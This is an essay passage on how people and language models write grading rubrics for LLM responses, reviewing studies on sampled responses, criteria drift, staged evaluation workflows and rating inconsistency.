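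Sampled responses help most when the instruction gives no sign of what is missing and at least one response reveals it. In Hasanbeig and colleagues' spreadsheet task, for example, a rubric writer may not wonder whether "unchanged" covers formatting until a response restyles a header.

The source of the samples matters too. Suppose a policy asks for the rate 10% of the time and otherwise calculates without it. A set of three of its responses will include both a question and a calculation 27% of the time. If the three responses come from different models, two of which ask 10% of the time and one 60%, the figure is 67%. These percentages are invented, but d'Aliberti and colleagues found that combining responses from two models covered more solutions than either model alone. Different models can still misread an instruction in the same way.

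Human rubric writers can use responses in a similar way. At the data company Surge AI, experts read several model responses to a prompt and restate what the user wants and why before writing any criteria. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for help improving their Spanish while fluently summarizing an economics article in Spanish. A rubric based only on the literal request would reward lists of beginner vocabulary, and training on it would teach the policy to ignore context. A careful writer could tell from this prompt alone that the user isn't a beginner, but the savings question contains no such clue. The paper doesn't compare rubrics written with and without this preparation, so its effect is unknown.

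### Learning from outputs or drifting towards them

In Shankar and colleagues' 2024 study of criteria drift, practitioners checked how well a model extracted names from tweets. They added criteria when they met a new kind of bad output, and they reinterpreted existing criteria to fit what the model did. For example, two of them first required every extracted item to be a proper noun, but later wanted to require this of only most items.

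Grading outputs can reveal an ambiguity in a criterion. For example, all the participants had a criterion against hashtags in the output. One took this to mean that the model shouldn't extract "Nike" from "#Nike" at all, while another wanted "Nike" without the symbol. Both got the same automatic check, which looked only for the # character and so matched only the second reading. The first participant had to grade several outputs before being able to state the criterion more precisely.

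Adding a criterion for a newly discovered fault looks like learning. Relaxing "every" to "most" is harder to classify, because the participants may have realized that their first standard was unreasonable or may have lowered it to suit the model. Shankar and colleagues doubt that people's criteria would settle with more time, since people adapt them to whatever outputs they are judging. But their study was small, covered one task and gave participants little time to revise.

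*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2024; published at a conference in 2026) made a more systematic comparison. Ten experts (dietitians and mathematics teachers), ten members of the public and five language models wrote criteria from a prompt, then revised or added to them after seeing three responses. People often added criteria to address something wrong or missing in the responses. For instance, when a response recommended potentially harmful diets, a dietitian added a criterion against them. The language models didn't flag those diets, and their new criteria mostly described what the responses already contained.

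The study also counted criteria that called for follow-up questions, a choice similar to the one in the savings example. In the nutrition tasks, dietitians wrote an average of 2.6 such criteria before seeing any responses and added or revised 0.6 afterwards. The language models wrote none at either stage. These were 2024 models with very simple instructions, and current models may do better.

Szymanski and colleagues ask whether the changes are genuine drift or overfitting to the responses. They recommend that experts write criteria before seeing any responses and, if resources allow, review responses later for errors and omissions. They advise using language models only at the first stage, because models given responses may build those responses' flaws into the criteria. They didn't test whether criteria from either stage led to more accurate grading.

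*RubricBench* suggests that people can do well at the first stage, since evaluators were usually right when they used its instruction-only rubrics. But each rubric combined the work of two annotators and a reviewer, and the team tried some of the rubrics on other responses before finalizing them.

Some apparent drift in people's judgments may just be inconsistency. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The average rating rose by 0.44 points out of 10, which could be chance. Individual ratings varied so much that only a change of more than about 4.4 points could confidently be counted as a real change of opinion. The importance participants gave to qualities such as originality and clarity stayed stable, so a person can reverse a verdict on one output without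 changing their criteria.

Researchers could separate learning from fitting by showing two groups different outputs for the same unclear instruction. If both groups added the same new requirements, the outputs would have helped them understand the task. If the group that saw only calculations came to require a number, and the group that saw only clarifying questions came to require a question, each would have adopted the reading it was shown. The same test would work for rubric generators. Szymanski and colleagues showed everyone the same three responses to each prompt, so their results can't distinguish learning from fitting.
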